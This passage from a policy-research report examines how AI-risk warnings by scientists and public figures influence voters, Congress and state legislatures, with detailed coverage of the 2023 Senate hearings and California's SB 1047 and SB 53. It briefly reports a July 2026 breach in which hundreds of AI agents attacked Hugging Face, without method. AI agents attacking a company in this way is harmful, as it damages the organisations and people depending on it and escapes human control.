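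A British experiment reached a similar result by a different method. Social Change Lab's randomised trial of March 2026 had 3,467 adults read about harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm, the strongest theme, scored 100, job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. Extinction came last in both studies, but Trippenbach and colleagues did not test an environmental theme, so their results cannot show whether it would also have outscored jobs among Americans.

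The American test and the British trial both came before the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, in which hundreds of AI agents attacked the company. If extinction messages are weak because they are abstract, the breach should have strengthened them by making loss of control easier to picture. Repeating either experiment now would show whether the messages ranked low because of the subject itself or because people had no example yet.

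Another objection to extinction talk, raised by some researchers and campaigners, is that it distracts people from discrimination, fraud and other harms that AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, a co-author of the Swiss agenda-setting study, tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, highlighted its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

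This is good evidence that worrying about one kind of risk doesn't make a person worry less about the other. The same may not be true of newspapers and legislatures, which have limited space and time. A committee that spends its spring on a frontier AI bill may have no time for a bill on hiring software, even if every voter cares about both. Hoes and Gilardi also found that their extinction messages did raise concern, which is a reason for less pessimism about such messages, although a message can change what people believe about a risk and still be a poor way to get them to sign something.

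### Who gives the warning

All three studies varied what the warning was about. None compared a scientist with an entertainer or a politician giving the same warning, so they cannot show whether Hinton is more persuasive than Bernie Sanders. Evidence on how the speaker affects persuasion has to come from older research on other subjects.

Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss's *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951) is the classic experiment on how trust in a source affects persuasion. Yale students read identical articles attributed to a source they trusted or to one they didn't. For an article on whether engineers could soon build an atomic submarine, the trusted source was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and the distrusted one was the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across the topics, a net 23 per cent of readers moved towards the article's position when they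 trusted the source, compared with about 7 per cent when they didn't. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the argument but forgot where it came from. If the same holds for AI, a warning from a famous scientist is more believable at first, but after a month its effect depends mostly on the argument.

Credibility could help scientists more than company heads. The Future of Life Institute found that Americans most wanted international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations to decide how advanced AI develops, with technology companies fourth. In 2023, 82 per cent of those polled for Axios's report did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. People who distrust technology executives may still believe one who warns about his own product, because the warning seems to go against his interest.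 The studies above did not test that either.

National fame may also matter less than it appears to. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research from the 1940s which found that conversations with opinion leaders in their own communities influenced Americans' votes more than the mass media did. On this account, Coxon's 169 million views mattered most when viewers went on to discuss the subject with colleagues or family who trusted them.

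Party loyalty can outweigh the content of a politician's message. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave students descriptions of a welfare policy and told some of them which party supported it. Liberals and conservatives followed their own party whether the policy was generous or strict, and thought they had judged it on its merits. Party had made little difference to concern about AI. Travis M., in *What's scaring people about AI?*, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. In YouGov's poll of late May 2026, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly.

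The September AP-NORC poll suggests this may be changing. About three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, but only about half of Republicans did. Over the summer, Donald Trump had opposed slowing AI down, while Sanders and other politicians on the left had become some of the most vocal supporters of a slowdown. The gap could come partly from differences between the two pollsters, and few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI. But if the gap is real, it is what one would expect from Cohen's experiment. A warning from Sanders could then gain support among Democrats and lose it among Republicans, which would make Republican critics of the AI companies, such as Josh Hawley, more valuable as messengers than one would guess from their numbers.

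### What the exit poll measured

The figure that most seems to contradict AI's low salience appears to come from an election-day question about data centres, not AI as a whole. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that 56 per cent of voters called "AI and data centers" a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, which makes the answer sound like a judgement on AI in general. The number matches an NBC News exit poll in which, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, 23 per cent called data centres crucial and 33 per cent called them a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* likewise reported that "AI data centers" were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue.

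The question also let voters call any number of factors crucial. Someone who voted mainly because of grocery prices could truthfully say that data centres were a major factor too. So the 56 per cent is compatible with AI's absence from the top of Navigator's list, and it doesn't mean that half the electorate based their vote on AI.

Data centres were already an election issue ten months before Coxon resigned. In November 2025, Broadband Breakfast's *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) carried an AP report that electricity costs had been a key issue in the elections for governor in New Jersey and Virginia. In Georgia, Democrats had just unseated two Republicans on the commission that regulates utilities. Georgia Power had raised rates six times in two years, and its typical residential customer paid about $175 a month. Utilities across the country had sought or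 won more than $34 billion in rate increases in the first nine months of 2025, over twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres were only one cause, alongside spending on the power grid, but residents could see and oppose them.

Campaigners gave similar explanations for the 2026 results. Lori Lodes, president of the environmental group Climate Power, said data centres had "defined affordability" for people. Brendan Steinhauser runs the Alliance for Secure AI, which warns about advanced AI, so he might have had reason to claim the vote for his cause. But he attributed it to fear of losing jobs, rising local energy prices and the corruption of "Big Tech oligarchs", and did not mention loss of control over AI.

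Opposition to data centres is partly linked to views about AI, however. CBS found that most voters thought AI did more harm than good and that these voters opposed having a data centre nearby, while those who expected AI to help society were more open to one. Some voters may oppose data centres because they already disliked AI, while for others a data centre may have caused the dislike. CBS's polling earlier in the year suggests that local concerns are the stronger cause of opposition, since sceptics mostly expected damage to the environment and local resources. More people thought data centres would be good for local tax revenue than bad for it.

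Polls that compare concern about jobs with concern about losing control of AI give more mixed results. When the Foundation for American Innovation asked voters whether economic disruption or AI escaping human control worried them more, they leaned towards economic disruption. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70 per cent of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. But JUST Capital, a non-profit that surveys Americans about business, asked supporters of an AI pause which concern they most wanted it to address. Data privacy and security came first with 21 per cent, followed by safety, including loss of control, with 20 per cent, and fewer chose job losses. Supporters of a pause are therefore more likely than voters in general to share the public figures' fears.

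Many people worry about both losing jobs to AI and losing control of it. In the AP-NORC poll, about as many wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the AP that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. When asked about control, he mentioned *The Terminator* and said there was nothing he could do about it.

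The polls suggest that a large majority shares the figures' fear of losing control of AI, but that far fewer voters act on it than on bills, jobs and dislike of large technology companies. How advocates should respond depends on whether anger about nearer problems can lead to rules for frontier AI, and Trippenbach and colleagues think it can. They describe AI as part of wider grievances about insecure modern life, and want campaigners to use concern about jobs and children to build demand for "structural measures" against AI's risks.

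Leicht, in *Seductive Salience*, starts from much the same observation but draws the opposite lesson. He writes that "AI politics will be about politics, not AI". Once AI becomes a prominent issue, he argues, voters will blame it for any rise in unemployment, and politicians will attach it to causes they already have. He thinks Sanders's wing of the Democratic Party would have turned against AI in some form without help from people worried about extinction. He would keep rules for frontier models out of public attention for as long as possible because they need precision. He acknowledges the democratic objection to delaying the public's say, but answers that elected representatives deserve a chance to work out a solution before voters judge it.

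The November results give Leicht some support. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres. These measures limit where companies can build but do not change how AI models are tested or controlled. The evidence is modest, because a local ballot measure could hardly regulate frontier models, and several candidates who won that day had campaigned for rules to regulate them.

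## How warnings reach lawmakers

Voters who worry about AI but choose candidates on the cost of living put little pressure on legislators, so warnings have to get lawmakers' attention in other ways. The press can report a warning, and constituents or lawmakers themselves may react to the coverage. Public figures can also warn lawmakers directly by testifying at hearings, meeting senators in private or phoning them. Geoffrey Hinton briefed lawmakers in September 2026, and the campaign group ControlAI relies heavily on its own briefings.

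### Through constituents and the press

Constituents send Congress far more messages than its staff can read carefully. Noveck (2025) told a House subcommittee that the total exceeds 81 million a year, including emails, calls and requests for tours, while staff numbers have been shrinking. That averages about 150,000 messages a year for each of the 535 members, or more than 400 a day. An office may notice if forty people call about AI in one week, but it can easily miss a single letter from someone who read about Jacob Coxon's resignation.

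Calls from ordinary people may still help counter suspicion about the motives behind AI safety advocacy. *Talking to Congress*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a few executives, lobbyists and researchers dominate the discussion of AI safety in Washington, so potential allies there see the cause as a billionaire-backed attempt at regulatory capture. Constituents are harder to suspect of that, although the post offers this as an argument about tactics and does not measure the effect.

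Whether lawmakers respond to the public at all is difficult to establish, because both tend to discuss the same things at the same time. Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019), in *Who Leads?*, used Twitter to find out who moved first. They collected 651,116 messages that members of Congress sent in 2013 and 2014, and compared them with messages from four groups of users:

- about 25,000 Americans chosen at random
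- 10,000 people who followed at least one of five major news outlets (the "attentive" public)
- 10,000 people who followed three or more Republican members of Congress and no Democrats
- 10,000 people who followed three or more Democratic members and no Republicans.

They added the posts of the 36 largest news outlets. A computer model sorted all these messages by subject, and the researchers kept 46 political issues, such as gun violence, the minimum wage and Ebola. They then calculated the share of its attention that each group gave to each issue each day. Like the Swiss agenda-setting study, this one used vector autoregression, looking back over the previous seven days.

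If Democratic supporters devote 10 per cent of their messages for a single day to an issue that nobody had been discussing, the model predicts that Democrats in Congress will give it about 3 percentage points of attention, adding together the daily shares over the next 15 days. The same jump among the attentive public predicts about 2.25 points, and among the general public about 2. The drop is steeper for Republican members, from about 3 points for their own supporters to 1.5 for the general public. Influence in the other direction was weaker. When members of Congress raised an issue, Republican supporters responded with only about 1 point.

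Legislators were more likely to follow the public than to lead it, but they mostly followed their own supporters. The general public has even less influence than the estimates suggest, because its interest in politics is so low that its attention to an issue rarely jumps by 10 points. News outlets add to supporters' influence, because their coverage predicted what Congress discussed better than Congress's discussions predicted their coverage, and the outlets mostly followed committed partisans.

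If AI works the same way, the number of people who saw Coxon's thread matters less than whether party activists took it up. That would currently favour Democrats, who are more likely than Republicans to think that AI is developing too fast. But AI was not one of the 46 issues, and Barberá and colleagues say their results are descriptive, not causal. An outside event could prompt both activists and legislators to post, with activists posting first. State lawmakers may also listen to a different mix of voices. *Bottom Up?*, which analysed more than 122 million Twitter messages from 2018 and 2021, found that they respond to several influences at once.

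### What a rise in public attention to AI does in Congress

Schiff asked the same question about AI alone, comparing public tweets with the hashtag #AI, tweets by members of Congress and *New York Times* articles from 2017 to 2019. For each pair of groups, his main analysis estimated how much one group's weekly attention rose when the other's did. He measured the rises in standard deviations, which show how much a series typically varies.

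The baseline was 6.66 congressional messages about AI a week. In a week when public posting was one standard deviation higher, the model predicts 1.49 more messages, which Schiff reports as a rise of 22.4 per cent. A similar rise in *New York Times* coverage was associated with 0.87 more messages, or 13.1 per cent. These increases amount to only one or two extra messages a week from the whole of Congress. Fewer than half of the members who used Twitter posted about AI even once in the three years.

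The results changed when he separated the messages by theme.

| Theme of the messages | Baseline messages per week | Change with more public posts | Change with more newspaper coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI messages | 6.66 | +22.4% | +13.1% |
| Economic innovation | 2.28 | +20.2% | +18.0% |
| Ethics and social risks | 1.98 | +13.1% (not significant) | +13.6% (not significant) |
| International competition | 0.81 | +3.7% (not significant) | +3.7% (not significant) |

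A result is not significant here if chance could produce one that large more than 5 per cent of the time. The estimates for ethics are well above zero, and with fewer than two messages a week, the study could easily have missed a real effect. It therefore gives no good evidence that public concern about AI's risks influenced Congress, but it doesn't rule out that it did.

The share of AI messages from members of Congress that discussed ethics grew from almost nothing to about half over the three years, while the share of public posts that did so rose only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8. Schiff suggests that this may reflect a divide between the public and elites. If so, members' interest in the risks did not come from the people posting about AI, and the likely sources are experts, advocacy groups and colleagues.

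A second analysis modelled all three groups together and estimated the effect of the previous two weeks' activity. Public posting accounted for 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in congressional attention, Congress had no detectable effect on the public, and the newspaper's influence was borderline. This makes it less likely that the public was repeating the *New York Times*. Neither analysis can rule out that an outside event prompted all three groups to discuss the subject, and neither traced a message through to a bill.

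Schiff thinks his finding that the public leads Congress partly contradicts that of Barberá and colleagues. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because people who post under #AI are unusually interested in the subject. Schiff notes that they also tend to be younger, more educated and more often male than other Americans. They resemble the attentive public in the Barberá study more than its random sample, and that study also found that Congress responds somewhat to the attentive public. It is even less clear whether any of this still applies, since the data predate ChatGPT.

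### Emails, stories and briefings

Direct contact with lawmakers is easier to test because researchers can decide who gets a message. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021. They randomly assigned six versions of the email. Some contained a story, some contained expert information and some, as a control, contained only background about the think tank. Half framed AI as a matter of technological competition and half as a matter of ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a faulty facial recognition match.

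Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the material, or registered for or attended a webinar for legislators that December. Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent over the control, and stories raised it by 34 per cent, though their summary for general readers gives 30 per cent for stories. By either figure, stories were as effective as expert information, even on a highly technical subject. The ethical framing was also as effective as the economic one, regardless of the legislator's party.

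That last result contrasts with Schiff's Twitter study, in which the ethics theme had no clear effect. This may be because a think tank's email comes with an offer of help, unlike a surge of tweets, or because state legislators differ from members of Congress. The experiment is stronger evidence of cause because it assigned the messages at random. But clicks are a limited measure. If 10 offices in 100 clicked on the control email, a 34 per cent rise would mean 13 or 14 did, and the person clicking could have been an aide. None of the emails came from a famous person, so the experiment tests the effect of a warning's content, not of who gives it.

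Offices engaged more in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. Advocates therefore get the best response from well-resourced legislatures that are new to the subject, while the legislatures with the least access to information are harder to reach.

A legislator who opens an email about AI may not come to favour regulating it. *When Tried and True Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (2021) tested messages to state legislators about public investment in childcare and found that stories could reduce their support. This doesn't contradict Schiff and Schiff, who didn't measure support.

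Meetings seem to influence legislators more than emails do. Adam Zelizer, a political scientist who worked for a caucus in a Southern state legislature, briefed about 75 legislators on real bills. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and chose four at random for each legislator, so that he could compare a bill's support among those he had briefed on it and those he hadn't. The briefings had a real but modest effect on whether legislators supported a bill, as he explained in the Niskanen Center interview *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018), the dissertation behind the experiment, also examined cue-taking, in which legislators adopt a colleague's position. If cue-taking is common, a scientist who convinces one respected senator may gain several votes without meeting the others. However, Zelizer's bills were already on the agenda, and briefing legislators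 on a bill is a different task from persuading them that a new problem exists.

Some scientists also work in congressional offices. Kiri Wagstaff spent two decades on machine learning for space exploration at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, then advised Senator Mark Kelly on AI in 2023 and 2024. She came to Washington on a fellowship that places scientists in government (Wagstaff, 2026). Advisers like her rarely appear in the news, but they can explain a public warning to a senator and judge whether a bill would address it.

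### What witnesses at hearings change

Committee hearings are the most visible form of direct contact. The committee's chair controls who appears, except that the minority party can call its own witnesses on at least one day. According to *How Congress Gathers Information* (Cambridge University Press, 2025), legislators choose witnesses who suit their legislative goals and political interests. A public figure who testifies has usually already caught the chair's attention, so testifying is better evidence of influence before the hearing than after it.

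*How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2022) covers 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018. A quarter of the witnesses were government officials, about 9 per cent came from corporations, and about 8 per cent came from think tanks and universities. Committees exploring a subject without a bill invited more officials, academics and think-tank researchers, while those considering a particular bill turned more to trade unions, trade associations and membership groups, which could tell them who would support or oppose it. In a draft paper, Dye similarly predicts that academics will make up a larger share of expert witnesses while an issue is new, and a smaller share once organisations closer to politics have produced their own analyses.

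On this evidence, scientists who warn about AI will have the easiest access at the start, while the committee is still defining the problem. Similarly, *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and found that they initially deferred to nonpartisan experts on AI, before the subject became more partisan.

Congress also employs fewer scientists than it once did. In 1995 the new Republican majority abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had given Congress neutral advice on emerging technology. Ban and colleagues found that the committees that had relied most on Congress's internal information then sharply reduced the number of technical and scientific witnesses they invited, rather than inviting more to compensate. Committees seem to need some expertise of their own to know whom to invite.

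*From Debate to Statute* (2026) traced statements in committee through to changes in a bill's text. Technical statements influenced the bill's substance but not its organisational or symbolic parts. Lawmakers seldom copied a witness's wording. Witnesses mostly changed how the committee described the problem, and the new text followed from that description. The evidence comes from a single bill, but it suggests that scientists influence what a bill identifies as dangerous more than they influence its clauses.

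Research on the environmental movement finds a similar division of labour. LegBranch's *Learning about legislative learning* reports that protests and rallies draw lawmakers' attention to neglected issues, while testimony helps ensure that the measures Congress adopts can achieve their aims. An open letter about AI is closer to a protest than to the expert advice someone gives in an hour with a committee. Public appeals may achieve little alone. *Advocacy, Information, and Policy Innovation* (2014) found that publicly visible advocacy had virtually no impact on policy change, and then asked whether information that policymakers seek out has more.

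### The Senate hearings of 2023

On 16 May 2023, Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing of the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology, which he chaired, with a recording made by AI. Software had cloned his voice, and ChatGPT had written the words. The subcommittee had no bill before it. The witnesses were Sam Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the industry.

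Altman asked Congress to create an agency that would license the most capable models and could withdraw a licence, to set safety standards that included tests for dangerous abilities, and to require independent audits. Montgomery wanted rules for particular uses of AI and did not think a new agency was necessary. Marcus and the Republican senator Lindsey Graham supported an agency.

Extinction barely came up at the hearing. Blumenthal quoted Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that he might have had jobs in mind. Altman answered the question about jobs. He said that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong" only after Marcus pointed out that he had not said what his worst fear was. Altman's fame had brought him to the hearing, but the senators' existing concerns shaped much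 of what he talked about.

The evening before, he had also spoken to lawmakers privately, at a dinner for about 60 members of the House hosted by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican who became Speaker that October. In June, Lieu and colleagues from both parties introduced a bill to create a national commission on AI, which did not pass. Lieu had been calling for AI regulation since January, so the dinner cannot have prompted his interest, but it may have helped him interest others.

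On 25 July the subcommittee heard Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Bengio told senators that he had once expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but now thought it might be only years away. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI could enable many more people to carry out biological attacks. Russell wanted a mandatory off switch for systems that copied themselves or broke into other computers, and a power to take systems off the market if they broke the rules. The three described the danger more precisely than Altman had, and Russell also gave the senators specific rules to consider.

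On 8 September, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published a framework for AI legislation. It proposed an independent body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, along with legal liability for harms. Altman had suggested licensing to both senators when he appeared before them in May, so he plausibly influenced the framework's content. He shares the credit with at least Marcus and Graham. Congress had also licensed other risky industries for decades, so the senators probably didn't need a company head to give them the idea.

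The framework was a short outline, and Blumenthal and Hawley did not turn it into a bill during that Congress. In June 2023 they introduced a bill clarifying that AI companies could not use Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. When Hawley asked the Senate in December to pass it without a recorded vote, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, and a single objection is enough to block such a request. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced models to a federal testing programme before release. By then Altman had moved away from his own proposal and used his access to lawmakers to argue against it, telling the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

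### The closed forums

Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic majority leader, thought that ordinary hearings were too slow for AI. Between September and December 2023 he held nine private "AI Insight Forums" with three other senators, two of them Republicans. More than 60 senators came to the first, on 13 September, to hear Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates, trade union leaders, civil rights advocates and others. Schumer said afterwards that everyone had raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in overseeing AI. This agreement settled little, because the question left open which systems government should oversee and what it should be able to forbid.

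Senators could not question the guests in the usual way, and reporters could not attend. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected to letting the heads of the largest technology companies advise senators behind closed doors, and Hawley stayed away. But the format had one advantage for warnings about catastrophe. The eighth forum, held in December on extreme risks, brought together people who feared extinction and sceptics such as the computer scientist Andrew Ng, whereas a committee chair might have invited only one side.

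The four senators published their conclusions in May 2024 as a "roadmap". Its most concrete request was for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-military AI research, which the company heads had good reason to welcome. On extreme risks, it encouraged committees to work out when the government should require tests of a model before release. It contained no bill text and left the drafting to the committees. The forums had therefore raised AI on the Senate's agenda without deciding what a law would require.

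### Bills with and without famous witnesses

Some bills that appeared soon after the hearings were revised versions of earlier proposals. Two days after Altman testified, Senator Michael Bennet of Colorado reintroduced his 2022 proposal for a federal commission to regulate digital platforms, with new language covering AI. The surge of attention gave him a reason to revise the bill and a better chance of publicity.

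In that Congress, the Senate proposal closest to a frontier AI bill came from Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and four colleagues from both parties. It would have created an office to review the most powerful models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers. They introduced it in December 2024, 19 months after Altman's testimony and about two weeks before the Congress ended, so it lapsed without a vote. Romney was retiring and could not reintroduce it.

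President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and to share the results of safety tests. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the AP that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain and come away with more to worry about. Scientists and company heads had been warning the White House for months by then, so the film was at most one influence among many. But it reached the person who could sign the order, which few entertainers' warnings can do. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

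The AI bill that did become law had little to do with any of these warnings. The Take It Down Act, which Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced in June 2024, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them. Cruz took up the cause after learning about Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate had used AI to make fake nude pictures of her. Trump signed the act in May 2025. Berry had no fame or technical credentials, and her story was much like the one about Robert Williams that Schiff and Schiff had emailed to legislators. But comparing the act with the frontier proposals is not a fair test of stories against expertise, because the act had advantages that scientists warning about a future loss of control did not. It covered a narrow harm that had already happened, it asked little of the companies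 building the most powerful models, and Melania Trump campaigned for it.

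## Public figures and the speed of state AI safety bills

Frontier AI bills stalled in Congress, but three states enacted them: California in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. Some of these bills had many more famous campaigners than others, and legislatures record exact dates, so we can check whether the bills with more famous campaigners passed faster.

California's SB 1047, introduced in 2024, had by far the most famous supporters, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and more than 100 people from the entertainment industry. Its well-known opponents included Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose ImageNet collection of labelled pictures helped start the modern AI boom. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

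### The bills and their dates

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, on 7 January 2025, and Newsom signed it 265 days later, on 29 September, according to Digital Policy Alert. The table gives day counts for the other bills, calculated the same way. The dates for SB 1047 come from FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which reproduces the legislature's log, and those for SB 813 come from LegiScan's *CA SB813*.

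| Bill | Introduced | Passed | Governor's decision | Days from introduction to decision | Best-known supporters | Best-known opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | 7 Feb 2024 | 29 Aug 2024 | Vetoed 29 Sep 2024 | 235 | Hinton, Bengio, Musk, Hollywood signatories | Li, Ng, LeCun, Pelosi, OpenAI |
| California SB 53 | 7 Jan 2025 | 13 Sep 2025 | Signed 29 Sep 2025 | 265 | Anthropic | Silicon Valley Leadership Group, Chamber of Progress |
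| New York RAISE Act | Mar 2025 | Jun 2025 | Signed Dec 2025 | About 290 | Hinton, Bengio | Technology investors and trade groups |
| California SB 813 | 21 Feb 2025 | 30 Aug 2026 | Signed 9 Sep 2026 | 565 | Fathom (sponsor) | Two Republican senators in committee |
| California AB 1405 | 21 Feb 2025 | Aug 2026 | Signed 9 Sep 2026 | 565 | No outside sponsor | – |

SB 1047 had the most famous supporters and got its decision soonest, but the calendar explains its speed better than they do. California's legislature must finish by 31 August in even-numbered years and by mid-September in odd ones, and it passes many of its contested bills in the last few days. SB 1047 passed two days before the end of the session, SB 813 one day before and SB 53 on the final day. Andrews, in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, reported that Governor Newsom had until 30 September 2024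 to decide on SB 1047. He vetoed it on 29 September and signed SB 53 on the same date in 2025. SB 53 took 30 days longer from introduction to decision because Wiener introduced it a month earlier in the year.

SB 813 and AB 1405 took more than twice as long because both stalled. Each chamber's appropriations committee sets aside bills that would cost money and decides on them all at one hearing, where members can quietly stop a bill. The Senate's committee held SB 813 on 23 May 2025, and nothing more happened until its author amended it 227 days later, on 5 January 2026. A bill left over from the first year of a session must pass its original chamber by the end of January in the second, and the Senate passed SB 813 on 27 January.

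Measuring from a bill's introduction can also be misleading, because legislators often add the main provisions later. SB 53 began as a bill to protect whistleblowers and to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. *Analysis of SB 53 (Wiener)*, a staff analysis from July (Bennett, 2025), still gave those as the bill's subjects, although the bill had reached its second chamber on 28 May (BillTrack50, *CA SB53*). Wiener added the duties on AI developers that summer. Counted from then, the safety rules became law in under three months. The Senate's 37–0 vote in May was therefore on a bill without them.

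The RAISE Act spent more than half of its time to enactment waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it. New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, near the end of its session, and she signed it in December. The start date of Illinois's SB 315 is the hardest to determine. Illinois numbers Senate bills in the order senators file them, so SB 315 was probably filed soon after the legislature convened in January 2025, about 18 months before the governor signed it. But legislators there often file nearly empty "shell" bills and fill them in later, so those 18 months may be a poor measure of how long anyone had been working on AI safety.

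### How SB 1047 gathered its famous names

Wiener published an outline of his proposal, SB 294, in September 2023, a few months after Hinton left Google, and introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Three groups sponsored the bill, which in California means that they helped to develop and promote it. One was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that organised a one-sentence statement in May 2023 saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The others were Encode Justice, a youth organisation, and Economic Security California Action, an economic justice group.

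The bill covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, which no existing model had reached. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, such as through a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The developer could not have released the model if the risk was unreasonable. From 2028, outside auditors would have checked compliance. The state attorney general could have sought penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones.

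California legislative staff cited two public warnings from 2023 as reasons why AI regulation was urgent. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 18 June, opens with a passage from a letter that current and former employees of AI companies had published that month. It then quotes the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, noting that Musk and Stuart Russell had signed it, and the extinction statement, listing Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei among the signatories.

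That is unusually direct evidence that legislative staff used a public warning to justify SB 1047, but weaker evidence that the warning changed anyone's vote, because the Senate had already passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. Signing a general statement also didn't commit anyone to a particular law, and Altman's company came out against SB 1047 in August.

The same analysis describes changes to the bill that came from detailed objections to particular clauses and didn't need a famous person's involvement. An earlier version let developers avoid most of the bill's duties by certifying that their model had no hazardous abilities. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that developers would have to certify this before training the model, but could only find out by training and testing it. The committee deleted the exemption, which removed the contradiction but was not what the chamber wanted.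 After complaints from programmers who publish their models openly, the committee also clarified that developers had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled.

### The argument in August

The public dispute over SB 1047 peaked in August 2024, when the bill was in its last committee. On 6 August Li argued in Fortune that it would punish developers for what other people did with their models, and that its shutdown rule would discourage companies from sharing models that universities and small firms relied on. The next day Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote to Newsom and legislative leaders that the bill was the bare minimum for effective regulation.

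Li's critics pointed out that her new company, World Labs, had taken money from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that was campaigning against the bill. But her argument did not depend on that connection, and she raised a real question about how responsible a developer should be for someone else's changes to its model. Supporters thought the committee had dealt with the worst of this problem, since the duties fell on companies that could afford a $100 million training run. Ng and LeCun objected to the whole approach. They thought government should regulate uses of AI, such as medical devices, rather than the underlying technology, much as it regulates the uses of electric motors rather than the motors. But some of the harms the bill covered, such as help with a biological weapon, would come from a general-purpose model with no regulated product involved.

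Bengio replied to Li in the same magazine that companies should not be allowed to assess themselves. The committee's staff had noted in June that the bill required much the same assessments that developers already claimed to carry out. Supporters and opponents disagreed most about whether a dangerous model was likely enough, and soon enough, to justify making those assessments compulsory.

Pelosi declared her opposition on 16 August, calling the bill well-intentioned but ill-informed and citing Li's expertise. Her statement is a public example of cue-taking, though she took the cue from a scientist rather than a fellow legislator. Her opposition carried weight with Democrats because she was the most senior Democrat in San Francisco, which Wiener also represented.

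Amodei influenced the bill's requirements through his company. In a detailed letter in July, Anthropic offered conditional support and listed the changes it wanted, and the version that left committee in mid-August adopted several of them. The amended bill dropped the proposed state division that would have supervised developers, softened the legal standard they had to meet and made it harder for the attorney general to sue before any harm had occurred. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Because his influence on the text came through a letter from a company that would have to comply, it was closer to ordinary lobbying than to a public warning.

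Elon Musk announced his support for California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, on 26 August 2024. He called it a tough decision, and his own company, xAI, would have had to follow the rules. The Assembly passed the bill two days later by 48 votes to 16, with 41 needed. Only two of the 48 were Republicans, the group most likely to follow Musk, so the bill would have passed without his support even if he had persuaded both of them.

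The Senate approved the Assembly's changes on 29 August by 30 votes to 9, after only one senator had voted against the bill in May. The amendments had made the bill milder, so the growing opposition probably reflects the public fight and the lobbying that came with it. This fits the thermostat-like pattern of feedback that Baumgartner and Jones described. The fame of the people involved had helped turn a technical bill that almost nobody opposed into one where a senator's vote was treated as a sign of loyalty to the technology industry.

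### A governor with two lists of names

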